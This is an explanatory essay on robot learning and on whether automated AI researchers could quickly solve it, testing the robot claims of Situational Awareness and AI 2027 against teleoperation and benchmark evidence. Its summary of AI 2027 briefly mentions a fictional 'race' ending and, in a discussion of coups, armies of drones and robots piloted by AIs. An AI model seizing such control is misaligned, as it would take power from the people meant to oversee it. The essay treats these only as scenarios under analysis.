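# Would superhuman AI researchers quickly solve robot learning?

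## What is robot learning, and how is a robot trained today?

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which robots acquire skills from data or from trial and error, instead of following motion programs that engineers wrote by hand. Hand-written programs still dominate industry. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of them repeat fixed movements at a station that engineers arranged around them, which works as long as every part arrives in the same place. Learning is meant for less predictable situations, such as laundry, cluttered shelves, or a part that lies slightly askew.

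Learned robot skills have improved quickly in the 2020s, though more slowly than chatbots. Some forecasters expect that AI systems able to do machine-learning research would soon close the gap. Whether that is plausible depends on how robots are trained, because some of the work runs on computers and some needs a physical machine, a person and time.

### One pin, one hole

Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to pick up a metal pin and push it into a hole in a plate. Cameras, joint sensors and perhaps a force sensor in the wrist provide the input, and motors move the arm and gripper. The policy is the program or neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Many times a second, it takes in the latest images and sensor readings and outputs a command such as "two millimetres left, one down, gripper closed". Engineers call this closed-loop control because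 each movement changes what the robot senses, which in turn affects the next command.

To learn the policy, the arm needs examples. These usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator records a demonstration by steering the arm through the whole job while a computer stores the images, joint readings and commands. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) calls one such record an episode: the full sequence of observations, actions and outcomes during one task. Someone then pulls the pin out and lays it somewhere else, because a policy trained with the pin in only one spot will probably fail when it is in another. This resetting takes up a good part of the day. If a demonstration lasts 20 seconds and a reset 10, one robot yields 120 demonstrations in an hour of operation (a robot-hour, the unit in which researchers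 count real-world data and experiments). Episodes are scarce compared with the text used to train chatbots.

Training on these records is imitation learning: the policy learns to copy the demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning from situations to actions, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out. A review of the field, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), writes the objective as

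$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(o,\ell) - a\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is an observation (images and sensor readings), $\ell$ is the instruction in words, and $a$ is the command the operator gave at that moment. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes $\theta$ until the squared difference between the policy's command and the operator's, averaged over all recorded moments, is small. If the operator moved 3 mm left and the policy's output is 1 mm left, that moment contributes a squared error of 4.

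The formula does not measure whether the pin ends up in the hole. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a low imitation error does not guarantee success on the running robot, because each action changes the situations that follow, and the demonstrations may not cover them. A gripper that drifts a millimetre off the operator's path enters a situation for which it has no example, so its next command is worse and the errors compound. As a toy calculation, suppose each command has a 99% chance of keeping the arm in situations the demonstrations cover. The chance of staying in them for 100 commands is only about 37%. One common remedy, action chunking, has the policy output several commands at once. With ten commands per chunk, and the same 99% chance for each chunk, the chance over 100 commands rises to about 90%.

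Averaging causes a different failure. Suppose a clamp stands between the gripper and the hole, and half the operators steered 5 cm to its left and half 5 cm to its right. The mean command, zero, has the smallest squared error, but it drives the pin straight into the clamp. Many newer policies therefore use generative models, the family of models that includes image generators, to pick one of the valid movements instead of blending them. Researchers can also let a partly trained policy run and have an expert supply the right command wherever it ends up. *Physical AI* calls this interactive imitation.

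Reinforcement learning (RL) takes another route: training by trial and error against a score called the reward. For the pin, the reward could be 1 when it sits fully in the hole and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes early success count for more. No operator has to show the way. But someone must define the reward, detect success, and reset the scene after every attempt, and an arm that starts from random movements will almost never seat a pin, so it collects a long row of zeros and learns nothing from them. Imitation needs no reward at all, as the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) points out. Developers therefore often imitate first and use RL to improve the result.

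RL can improve an imitation-trained policy considerably. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that picked a carrot off a moving conveyor in 32 of 50 attempts after imitation training. Two rounds of RL with a learned reward raised its success to 42 of 50. Under unfamiliar conditions, its success rose from 8 of 25 to 17 of 25. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few attempts (each rate measured on 50 attempts has a standard error of five to seven percentage points), and even the better policy dropped or missed the carrot about one time in six.

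The last two steps are testing and revision. An engineer lays the pin in many positions, runs the policy and counts how often it succeeds. If it fails mostly when glare hides the rim of the hole, the operator records more demonstrations under glare, and the engineer retrains the policy and tests it again. In October 2026 the start-up Physical Intelligence began to sell this loop as a service. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers who upload data, fine-tune a model (train it further on their own task) on the company's computers, and run it on their own robots. 中村's *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026), a Japanese account of the service, notes that someone must still connect the robot, check it on site and handle its failures.

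Testing takes longer as policies get better. To be 95% confident that the pin policy succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 robot-hours for each version tested. Faster chips shorten training, but they shorten testing only if a simulator can replace the arm.

### From one skill to general-purpose policies

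A policy trained only on pins can't handle a carrot. Since about 2023, the leading approach to handling unfamiliar objects has been the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, then trained to output robot actions. Google's RT-1 mapped camera images and instructions to actions. Its successor, RT-2, added pretraining on images and text from the web, which let a robot act on words that were absent from its own demonstrations. From the outside, such a model resembles a chatbot with different inputs and outputs. It takes in photos and sensor readings and returns a list of actions, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* describes.

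Some designs use two models so that the robot can act quickly. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, pairs a slow model that interprets the scene and the goal with a fast policy that sends out actions 200 times a second. For the pin, a developer would fine-tune a VLA like this on the pin demonstrations. This should take fewer demonstrations than training from scratch, since the model has already learned a good deal about grasping in general. But Physical Intelligence says its models still need adapting to new tasks, places and robots.

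### Why hands are harder than legs

Robots that run and dance are now common, but that doesn't mean handling objects is nearly solved, because the two tasks pose different learning problems. A walking robot mostly controls its own body, whose weight and dimensions its makers know, and it touches the world through its feet. Its goal, to stay upright and move at the requested speed, is also easy to score.

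Developers can train low-level control almost entirely in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a low-level controller that learned in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, with physical properties varied at random, and then transferred directly to real robots. A separate policy in the same system, which connects head cameras, palm cameras and fingertip sensors to the joints, did not transfer as easily. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that for long household tasks, Helix 02 depended on data from the same surroundings where the robot would later work.

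The difficulty in manipulation comes from the object. When a pin meets the rim of a hole, a fraction of a millimetre decides whether it slides in or jams, a film of oil changes the friction, and the gripper may block the camera's view just then. The next object may not have appeared in any demonstration. Cloth is worse because it crumples and creases unpredictably, as Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), control programs that had been through a round of improvement inserted tubes in 88.6% of attempts, plugged in a charger in 22.7% and inserted a key in 18.2%. These were programs rather than trained policies, and their input included depth images from a simulator, so the figures are weak evidence about VLAs. The ordering is still consistent with tight fits being the problem.

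### One bench and every other place

Even if the pin policy now works 99 times in 100 on the bench where the operators recorded their demonstrations, it may succeed less often when the camera moves a little, the table is higher, the instruction is worded differently or the arm starts elsewhere. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists such factors and notes that their combinations multiply. Five settings for each of these four factors would give 625 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 6,250 runs on a physical robot. The paper reports over 700 runs per task on three tasks and proposes an algorithm that picks the most informative combinations to test.

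*ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the home-robot company Sunday, measures the drop. A laundry-folding policy trained only on the company's in-house data, without pretraining, succeeded in 96% of attempts in the environments from that data, but in 14% with new places and garments. With the full pretraining set of recorded human activity, both rates reached 100% (50 attempts each). These are the company's own tests of a single task, but they suggest that the breadth of the data explains the drop. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) similarly describes getting even a simple task right in a new setting or with new objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

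### What robot policies could do in late 2026

By November 2026 laboratories were reporting very high success rates on tasks they had chosen, while general-purpose policies still failed most of the time on unfamiliar ones. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's newest VLA, which the company tested on more than 200 tasks, from tying a bow to using a pipette. On live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots running the model sorted car parts into trays with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Neither outlet gives the number of attempts. Sunday reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, at a median of 2 minutes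 13 seconds per garment. Figure sent its robots into 30 homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. With no partial credit, they completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, while the same policy without pretraining managed about 9%, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Nobody has independently reviewed Figure's results, Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes. Success rates on academic benchmarks are much lower. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several generalist policies, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, without any task-specific training, and none passed 30% on any task. In the simulated tests of *X2Real* (2026), the benchmark team's own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions became unfamiliar, and policies often got partway through a task without finishing it. The benchmarks did not include the newest models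 from Google, Figure or Sunday, so the gap may come partly from the models and partly from the harder tests.

### Three meanings of "solved"

Sunday proposes that anyone who claims to have solved a robot task should state the robot's performance, the range of places and objects over which that performance holds, and how much extra data or tuning each new site needs. These quantities also help distinguish three things people mean when they say robot learning is solved, or soon will be.

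A robot reaches the single-task level when it does one job with high reliability, in a place where the developers may have gathered data beforehand. The reliability needed depends on the pace of work. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, Figure's earlier robots moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Market Business News. At that pace, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail about every 20 minutes, and someone would have to stay nearby. If Sunday's laundry result holds up, it meets this level and exceeds it in one respect, because the homes were new to the robot.

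At the many-tasks level, one policy can do a wide range of jobs in homes and factories it has no data from, with little or no extra training for each job. The pin policy would have to handle a different pin in a different plant, and then pack the finished parts. Figure's 30-home test is an attempt in this direction, but it covered three tasks, used task-specific training for each, and had a 44% failure rate.

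The manual-work level covers most of what people do with their hands for a living, from plumbing to elder care to electronics assembly. A robot at this level would learn a new job with about as much instruction and practice as a new employee gets, then do it at a useful speed. None of the companies above claims to be close. Figure says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Its competitor 1X is taking orders for a home robot, but owners can book a remote human expert to supervise chores the robot doesn't know. A forecast that automated researchers will soon "solve robotics" is therefore modest if it refers to single tasks, where examples already exist, and very ambitious if it refers to manual work.

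## What exactly do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 claim about robots?

The best-known versions of the forecast come from two texts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued for it in five short paragraphs of *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay on the coming decade of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story, told mostly month by month and backed by forecasts, in which superintelligent AI builds a robot economy. It more or less takes capable robots for granted.

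### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner gets to robots late in his argument. He thinks it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models will do the work of an AI researcher. The chips available by then could run perhaps 100 million such researchers, which might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He estimates only a tenfold speed-up from roughly a millionfold increase in research effort, mainly because experiments need computing power, which would stay scarce. He expects the result to be superintelligence, AI systems vastly smarter than people, which would then turn to other fields.

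Robotics matters at this point in Aschenbrenner's argument because he expects an industrial explosion. Factories would switch from human managers to AI managers directing human workers, and soon after that to "swarms of robots". He writes that he used to have some sympathy for the objection that, even if he is right about AI's cognitive abilities, robots lag too far behind for the physical economy to change much, and he gives his reasons for changing his mind.

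Situational Awareness argues that robot hardware, for years seen as the obstacle, is now "well on its way to being solved", and that what remains is "an ML algorithms problem" (ML is machine learning). Language models could learn from an entire internet of text, but no dataset of that size exists for robot actions. Developers therefore need cleverer methods, such as starting from a model trained on images and text and then adding synthetic data, simulation and "clever RL" (reinforcement learning). Many people are already working on this. If they have not finished when human-level AI arrives, hundreds of millions of automated researchers will very likely work out the rest, according to the essay.

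He uses the word "algorithms" broadly. The difficulty he describes is a shortage of data. If the pin-inserting arm from the previous section has seen too few demonstrations, rewriting the training code helps only if the new code can learn from fewer demonstrations or generate its own. Every method on his list is meant to do one or the other. So he is claiming that better algorithms can substitute for robot data, which is narrower than the slogan and easier to test. He offers no measurements to support this claim, and he makes his case for the hardware in one sentence.

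He also concedes that robots might cause "a few years of delay", though he doesn't expect a longer one. He names three causes: solving the machine-learning problems, building the first robots before robots can build factories, and testing in the physical world, which he calls "fundamentally slower" than testing in simulation. He doesn't say how much each would contribute, so the learning problem might account for a few months of the delay or for most of it.

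Earlier in the same chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner explains why weak robots would not hold up the automation of AI research itself. An AI researcher's job can be done "fully virtually", he writes, whereas biology may need laboratory work and human trials. This is reasonable for language models, but robot-learning research can only partly be done virtually. An automated researcher can train, test and revise a language model entirely inside a data centre. To test the pin policy, it needs an arm, a pin and somebody to put the pin back. Aschenbrenner answers in a footnote that superintelligences would do as much research as possible in simulation, and he mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and digital copies of factories. His optimism about robots therefore depends heavily on how much robot learning can be done in a simulator.

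### AI 2027: the robots arrive already working

*AI 2027* is a story by lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the blogger Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong track record. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The race ending contains the claim about robots that people usually cite.

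| Date in the race ending | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | An AI does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply |
| August 2027 | An AI does the same for all cognitive tasks in AI research |
| November 2027 | An AI is vastly better than the best human at AI research |
| December 2027 | An AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task |
| 2028 | The AI directs human workers in new factory zones |
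| End of 2028 | The factories turn out a million new robots a month |
| Late 2029 | Robots and factories overcrowd the zones, and new ones open worldwide |

In AI 2027's scenario, the United States and China each set up special economic zones in 2028, where officials waive most of the usual rules and an AI acts as central planner. Displaced workers move in for the high salaries. The AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, so they do the physical work while robots are scarce. Existing factories switch to making robots, as car plants switched to aircraft in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that with a million superintelligences in charge, this would go about five times as fast as it did then, but they say they are very uncertain. At a million robots a month, five months of output would equal all the industrial robots at work in 2025.

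Nearly all of the supporting argument in *AI 2027* is about producing robots, and it never describes how they learn to do anything. It calculates that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and it considers whether the robot economy would run out of raw materials. It also refers readers to the section on the industrial explosion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, and says its authors "basically agree with" that section. Its own summary of the race ending describes a "fast robot buildup" in which the country industrialises with the AI's help.

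Robot learning does not come up as a task in the preceding months either. In January 2027 OpenBrain trains its model on video games, coding challenges and research problems. It also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks. According to a note, this costs about $4 billion a year for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, which comes to 40 million hours of recordings. AI 2027 does not call any of these tasks physical. The same money would hire many teleoperators, though each would also need a robot. In March OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs, a form of memory that does not pass through text and a more efficient way to learn from solved problems. Both help with coding and research.

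The closest thing to a robot-learning step comes in September 2027, when a model called Agent-4 learns far more efficiently than its predecessors. The authors measure this in computation. They assume that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about $10^9$ seconds:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

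In AI 2027, Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less efficient than a person, so it needs roughly $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP to acquire the skills of one person, and in principle any person's skills. If this applied to physical skills, a robot might learn the pin task from a few demonstrations, much as a new employee does. This is probably the most charitable argument for getting from the AI of 2027 to the robots of 2028. But the calculation counts thirty years of living, much of it spent handling things, only as computation. OpenBrain can buy 4,000 times more computation, but if a robot also needed 4,000 times more practice than a person, new chips would not provide it. AI 2027 accepts that the general-purpose AIs of 2025 need both more computation and more data than a human learner.

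AI 2027's forecast of how fast AI improves after the superhuman coder also leaves out robots. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need if they worked only on software improvements, then shortens the estimate to account for AI help. All the milestones are cognitive. One passage describes the AIs of 2027 as "eclipsing all humans at all tasks", which, taken literally, would include physical work such as plumbing. It was probably meant in the narrower sense defined in the list of milestones, since the AI still needs human builders in 2028.

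In the slowdown ending, the months from October 2027 to February 2028 are about AI safety, control of computing power and relations with China. By February OpenBrain has a model that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but again nobody has trained a robot. In a discussion of coups, *AI 2027* does raise the possibility of armies of drones and robots "designed and piloted" by AIs in data centres. The word "piloted" is one of the few hints about how the machines would work. An AI able to steer a robot directly might not need a separately trained policy, which would make the learning problem quite different.

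### The argument as four premises

Neither text lays its case out step by step. A reconstruction that stays close to Aschenbrenner's paragraphs needs four premises:

1. Robot hardware that exists now, or will soon, is good enough for most manual work.
2. What keeps robots from doing that work is a lack of learning algorithms and training data.
3. Automated AI researchers can supply both, by finding better algorithms and by either producing the data or finding methods that need less of it.
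4. Their experiments do not need much physical time: few robot-hours, and few people to reset scenes and repair machines.

If all four hold, capable robots should follow soon after automated AI researchers.

The two texts rely on these premises to different degrees. Aschenbrenner needs the hardware to be nearly ready, because his case for calling the rest a machine-learning problem rests on it. *AI 2027* doesn't need this, because its superintelligences design better and cheaper robots and convert factories to build them. If current robot hands turn out to be too fragile or to have too little sense of touch, the scenario needs extra time for design and manufacture but can otherwise stay the same. It does, however, need the additional assumption that an AI can get a new machine right after very few physical prototypes.

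The researchers would also have to supply both algorithms and data. The evidence that AI can speed up machine-learning research bears directly on the algorithms, since finding a better training method for a robot is similar work to finding one for a chatbot. Data about the physical world is harder to produce by reasoning. Researchers can't work out by reasoning alone how much a film of oil changes the friction on a particular pin. They have to measure it, simulate it across a range of values, or train the policy to adapt to it. Better researchers would be better at all three, but the claim that they would quickly solve the data problem needs separate evidence, because the text used to train language models already existed.

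How fast all this goes depends on the premise about physical time. Suppose automated researchers produce 1,000 versions of the pin policy a week and give each the 25 robot-hours of testing that a 99.9% success rate calls for. They need 25,000 robot-hours a week, or about 150 arms running day and night. A large company could afford that, and most versions would fail early and need only a few attempts. Physical time therefore looks manageable for a single task. Testing a hundred jobs this way would take about 15,000 arms, without counting variation between workplaces. The premise becomes much harder to believe as the target moves from one task towards most manual work, unless simulation or some other shortcut replaces most of the physical tests.

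Aschenbrenner answers a similar worry about scarce computing power by arguing that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Some of this would presumably apply to robot-hours too, though he does not make that argument himself. His remark that physical testing is fundamentally slower suggests that he would accept the physical-time premise only in part.

### Almost no lag, or a few years

On the strong reading of the claim, robots will be able to do most manual work within months of AI systems first outperforming the best human AI researchers. On the weak reading, this will take a few years.

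Aschenbrenner explicitly holds the weak reading. He expects superintelligence by the end of the decade, so a delay of a few years would put capable robots in the early 2030s. That delay includes the first production ramp, so the learning problem alone might take less time. His goal is still ambitious, as he writes of automating all human labour and supposes that people might keep human nannies out of preference.

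*AI 2027* is closer to the strong reading, though not quite as close as the million robots suggest. It allows 16 months, from the superhuman researcher of August 2027 to the end of 2028, for robot design, factory conversion and the production ramp. Any learning that the factory robots need must be well advanced by sometime in 2028. But *AI 2027* describes "a variety of robots", and a million machines a month could include many with simple jobs. Manual work as a whole takes longer. In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete, and only a few niche trades, such as collecting old equipment for scrap, still have something to sell to the robot economy. So the lag to the manual-work level is about two years, near the short end of what Aschenbrenner allows.

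Kokotajlo and his co-authors would probably answer that two years is a long time for a superintelligence. By mid-2028 in AI 2027, the AI collective has experienced a century in six months, because its members think about 200 times as fast as people. Robots don't speed up in the same way, and one arm running without a break for six months records about 4,400 hours. In a note on the general problem, they grant that the AI has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. They suggest it makes up for this by having read everything, reasoning at great length before each decision, and learning faster than any human, so that people stay ahead at some niche skills for only a short period. That is plausible for a lawyer's or a planner's work, much of which is reading and reasoning, but much less certain for a hand that has to feel whether a pin is jamming.

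Some evidence could count against the strong reading but not the weak one. If robot-learning experiments needed a year of physical testing that nobody could shorten, *AI 2027* would have predicted its robots too early, but Aschenbrenner would still be within his margin. Only a larger obstacle would overturn the weak reading, such as a need for new hardware that takes a decade to develop, or for physical data on a scale that only an already large robot fleet could collect.

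Neither text contains much about robots that a reader could check in 2026. The notes to *AI 2027* include forecasts of test scores for using a computer, fixing software, hacking and research engineering, some of them for mid-2025 and early 2026, but none for robots. To find out whether the predictions about robots were on course, a reader would have to wait until 2028 or look for evidence elsewhere.

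### Earlier versions and later statements

The idea behind both texts is decades old. Aschenbrenner opens his chapter with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good's argument covers designing robots but doesn't address whether robots also have to practise. Aschenbrenner also thanks the researcher Carl Shulman, among others, for formative discussions, and cites growth modelling by Shulman and Tom Davidson to support his case for an explosion in AI research. He uses that modelling for the returns to research on algorithms, so it supports the idea that there will be superhuman AI researchers but doesn't show what they could do for robots.

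Since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors have revised their dates more than their account of robots. In July 2025 they moved their median date for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In November they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The robots would be delayed too, probably by more than the coder, because the authors think a later coder would also mean longer gaps between the milestones after it. The original text already said that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Applied to the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, that gives a range of about two months to almost four years, not including the time needed to convert factories.

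In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander divides the bottlenecks that sceptics raise into those that slow AI progress, such as computing power, and those that slow automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. The scenario's reply on AI progress is that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and Alexander notes that about half of all AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. Robot learning doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is a kind of AI progress, so the reply ought to apply, but some of its experiments, like factory construction, are limited by the speed of physical machines. The reply would cover robots only if smarter researchers could also get much more out of each robot-hour.

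Kokotajlo has since worked on a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which he discussed in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In this scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Employment probably could not fall that far unless machines did most manual work as well as office work, although some people might stop working once they could afford to. If robots are part of the explanation, this is an even more ambitious claim about them than the million a month, because it is meant to hold even after governments have slowed AI down.

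Other forecasters who expect a takeoff predict that robots will improve earlier and more gradually. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, household robots in 2028–2030 enter the phase that Waymo's robotaxis reached in 2025, in both reliability and adoption. That year, Waymo's cars carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but most cities had no service.

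## Is software, rather than hardware, what holds robots back?

The first premise is that robot hardware is, or soon will be, good enough for most manual work. Engineers can check this without better policies by having a person control the robot remotely. If the person can do a task this way, the hardware is good enough for that task, and what is missing is a policy that can control it as well.

### How the teleoperation test works

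Suppose an operator who sees only the pictures from the pin-inserting arm's cameras uses the arm to pick up the pin and push it into the hole. Then the arm's cameras, motors and gripper are good enough for the task, and a program that sent the right commands would also succeed, whether it was a trained policy or an AI controlling the arm in the operator's place. This is weaker evidence about the hardware if the operator watches the arm directly, since human eyes may judge depth better than the cameras do.

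Failures under remote control are harder to interpret. The gripper may be unable to hold the pin, but the robot may also respond too late, or the operator may have a bad view or no way to feel the pin touch the rim. The last three are faults in the link between person and robot, and a policy running on the robot would avoid some of them. These faults can also slow the operator down, so an operator's time is only an upper limit on how long the robot's body needs. A few minutes of remote control also don't show whether the fingers would survive a year of factory work.

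### What remote operators can do

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, ran something close to this test on ten household tasks. People did each task 40 times with their bare hands and 40 times through each of four remote-control set-ups, all driving the same kind of robot arm. One set-up used a virtual-reality headset. In two others, the operator moved a replica of the robot arm and the robot followed, and one of these also passed contact forces back to the operator. The team's own set-up added a trained model that makes the replica arm resist when the operator is heading for a failure. The table shows the average time of the successful attempts and the number of successes out of 40 for four of the tasks.

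| Task | Bare hands | VR headset | Replica arm with force feedback | Replica arm with learned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pen from its holder, uncap it, put it down | 7 s, 40 | 52 s, 33 | 36 s, 36 | 31 s, 40 |
| Fold a towel | 22 s, 40 | 234 s, 31 | 198 s, 35 | 157 s, 39 |
| Open a box and measure it | 23 s, 40 | 252 s, 30 | 163 s, 34 | 144 s, 39 |
| Scoop soybeans with a spoon | 12 s, 38 | 70 s, 27 | 54 s, 36 | 44 s, 39 |

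With the learned guidance, operators succeeded in at least 38 of 40 attempts at each of the ten tasks, but they took about four to nine times as long as people using their hands. With the headset, they succeeded in only 27 to 34. Both setups used the same robot, so most of the extra failures must have come from the interface. This is good evidence that the robot's body is adequate for these tasks. It is weaker evidence about manual work in general, because a team that studies remote control has little reason to pick tasks nobody can do by remote control.

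Other studies have measured similar slowdowns. In *DexViTac* (2026), one demonstration took 13.1 seconds by hand and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation, although the paper's figure of 84 teleoperated demonstrations an hour would mean only 43 seconds each. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), volunteers on their fourth attempt took a median of 37 seconds to move an eye-surgery instrument by hand and 111 seconds by remote control. The gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt, so part of the delay is due to inexperience. The remotely controlled instrument also took a shorter path, so the slower movements were not clumsier.

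A bad interface can make a capable robot look incapable. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten participants tried five tasks with three ways of controlling a robot. With an interface called AnyTeleop, nobody could type on a keyboard or wipe a whiteboard, because the robot responded too late for quick key presses and people misjudged the distance to the board. When they guided the arm by hand, they typed successfully in 71% of attempts. An engineer who had tried only AnyTeleop would have blamed the robot. Hand guidance is an easier test, though, since the person's own arm supplies the force and feels the contact. In *TypeTele* (2025), operators of a many-fingered robot hand couldn't use scissors or spray bottles with the usual control software, which copies the operator's finger positions. They could use both once the software worked from a set of suitable grasp types instead.

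Tight fits remain difficult. The closest test to the pin task is putting a peg in a hole. Operators in *DEX-Mouse* (2026) succeeded at this less often by remote control than in an attached set-up, probably because they had to translate between their own position and the robot's. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), operators assembled gears in 85 of 100 attempts when they had only camera images, and in 93 when they could also see force and touch readings. The team's trained policy assembled them 60% of the time, and π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence, 40%. The hardware could evidently do the job at least 93% of the time, so poor control caused most of the policies' failures. Operators also found it hard to rotate an object within the robot's fingers, but a helper that the team trained with RL did it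 reliably.

Home robots look worse. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's humanoid Neo in October 2025, a person with a headset controlled it for every chore, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025). Neo took over a minute to fetch a water bottle from the fridge and five minutes to put a few dishes and glasses in the dishwasher (DroneXL, 2025). It also took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). So the body could do these chores, but at a pace few customers would accept from a paid helper. It is unclear how much of the slowness was due to Neo and how much to the operator.

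### Touch and strength

None of these tasks needs much strength, and in nearly all of them a camera can see what the fingers are doing. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, a reply to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's, concentrates on work that does need strength and where a camera can't see the fingers. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand the article cites has 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, has 94. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, which its maker bills as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, could carry 4 kg.

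Sensor counts probably exaggerate the gap between robot and human touch. Some robot fingertips contain a tiny camera that watches a soft surface deform, which a count might list as one sensor. According to Communications of the ACM, these fingertips can reconstruct the shape of a contact to within 30 to 100 micrometres, whereas people need two points to be about 3 mm apart to feel them separately. People do better on other measures, such as telling textures apart, and a precise fingertip still falls short of a whole hand covered in tough, cheap sensors. Even so, touch hardware in laboratories is good enough for delicate work. Engineers at Columbia University built a hand with pressure sensors that held eggs and grapes without breaking them and turned a hex key around in its fingers, according to Columbia Magazine's *Robots Are Getting Touchy-Feely*.

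Robots lack strength mainly where their motors have to be small. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, two humanoids ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. But electric motors get much worse when they are shrunk to fit a finger, as Inference Magazine points out. A simple two-finger gripper avoids this because its motor can sit outside the fingers, but it gives up most of the finger movement. A plumber loosening a corroded fitting behind a sink needs strength and finger movement at the same time.

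The article mainly argues that today's robots could not do everything people can, even with a perfect simulator and the best possible learning algorithm. Better robots need new materials and parts. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, funds work on electronic skin and several kinds of artificial muscle. AI could suggest designs, but someone would still have to build them and test whether a sensor survives a month of hard use. If robots are limited by their hands, automated machine-learning researchers would have to wait for hardware to be built and tested, as human engineers do.

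### Brooks's case against today's humanoids

The best-known sceptic is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has worked with robot arms since the 1970s. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

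Part of Brooks's case is about hardware. Engineers have built human-like hands for decades, but he says nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength and lifetime that industry needs. The two-finger, parallel-jaw gripper dates from the mid-1960s and still dominates, and the German manufacturer Schunk sells over 1,000 kinds. The teleoperation test can't settle this point, because an operator who handles a fragile hand gently for an afternoon will pass.

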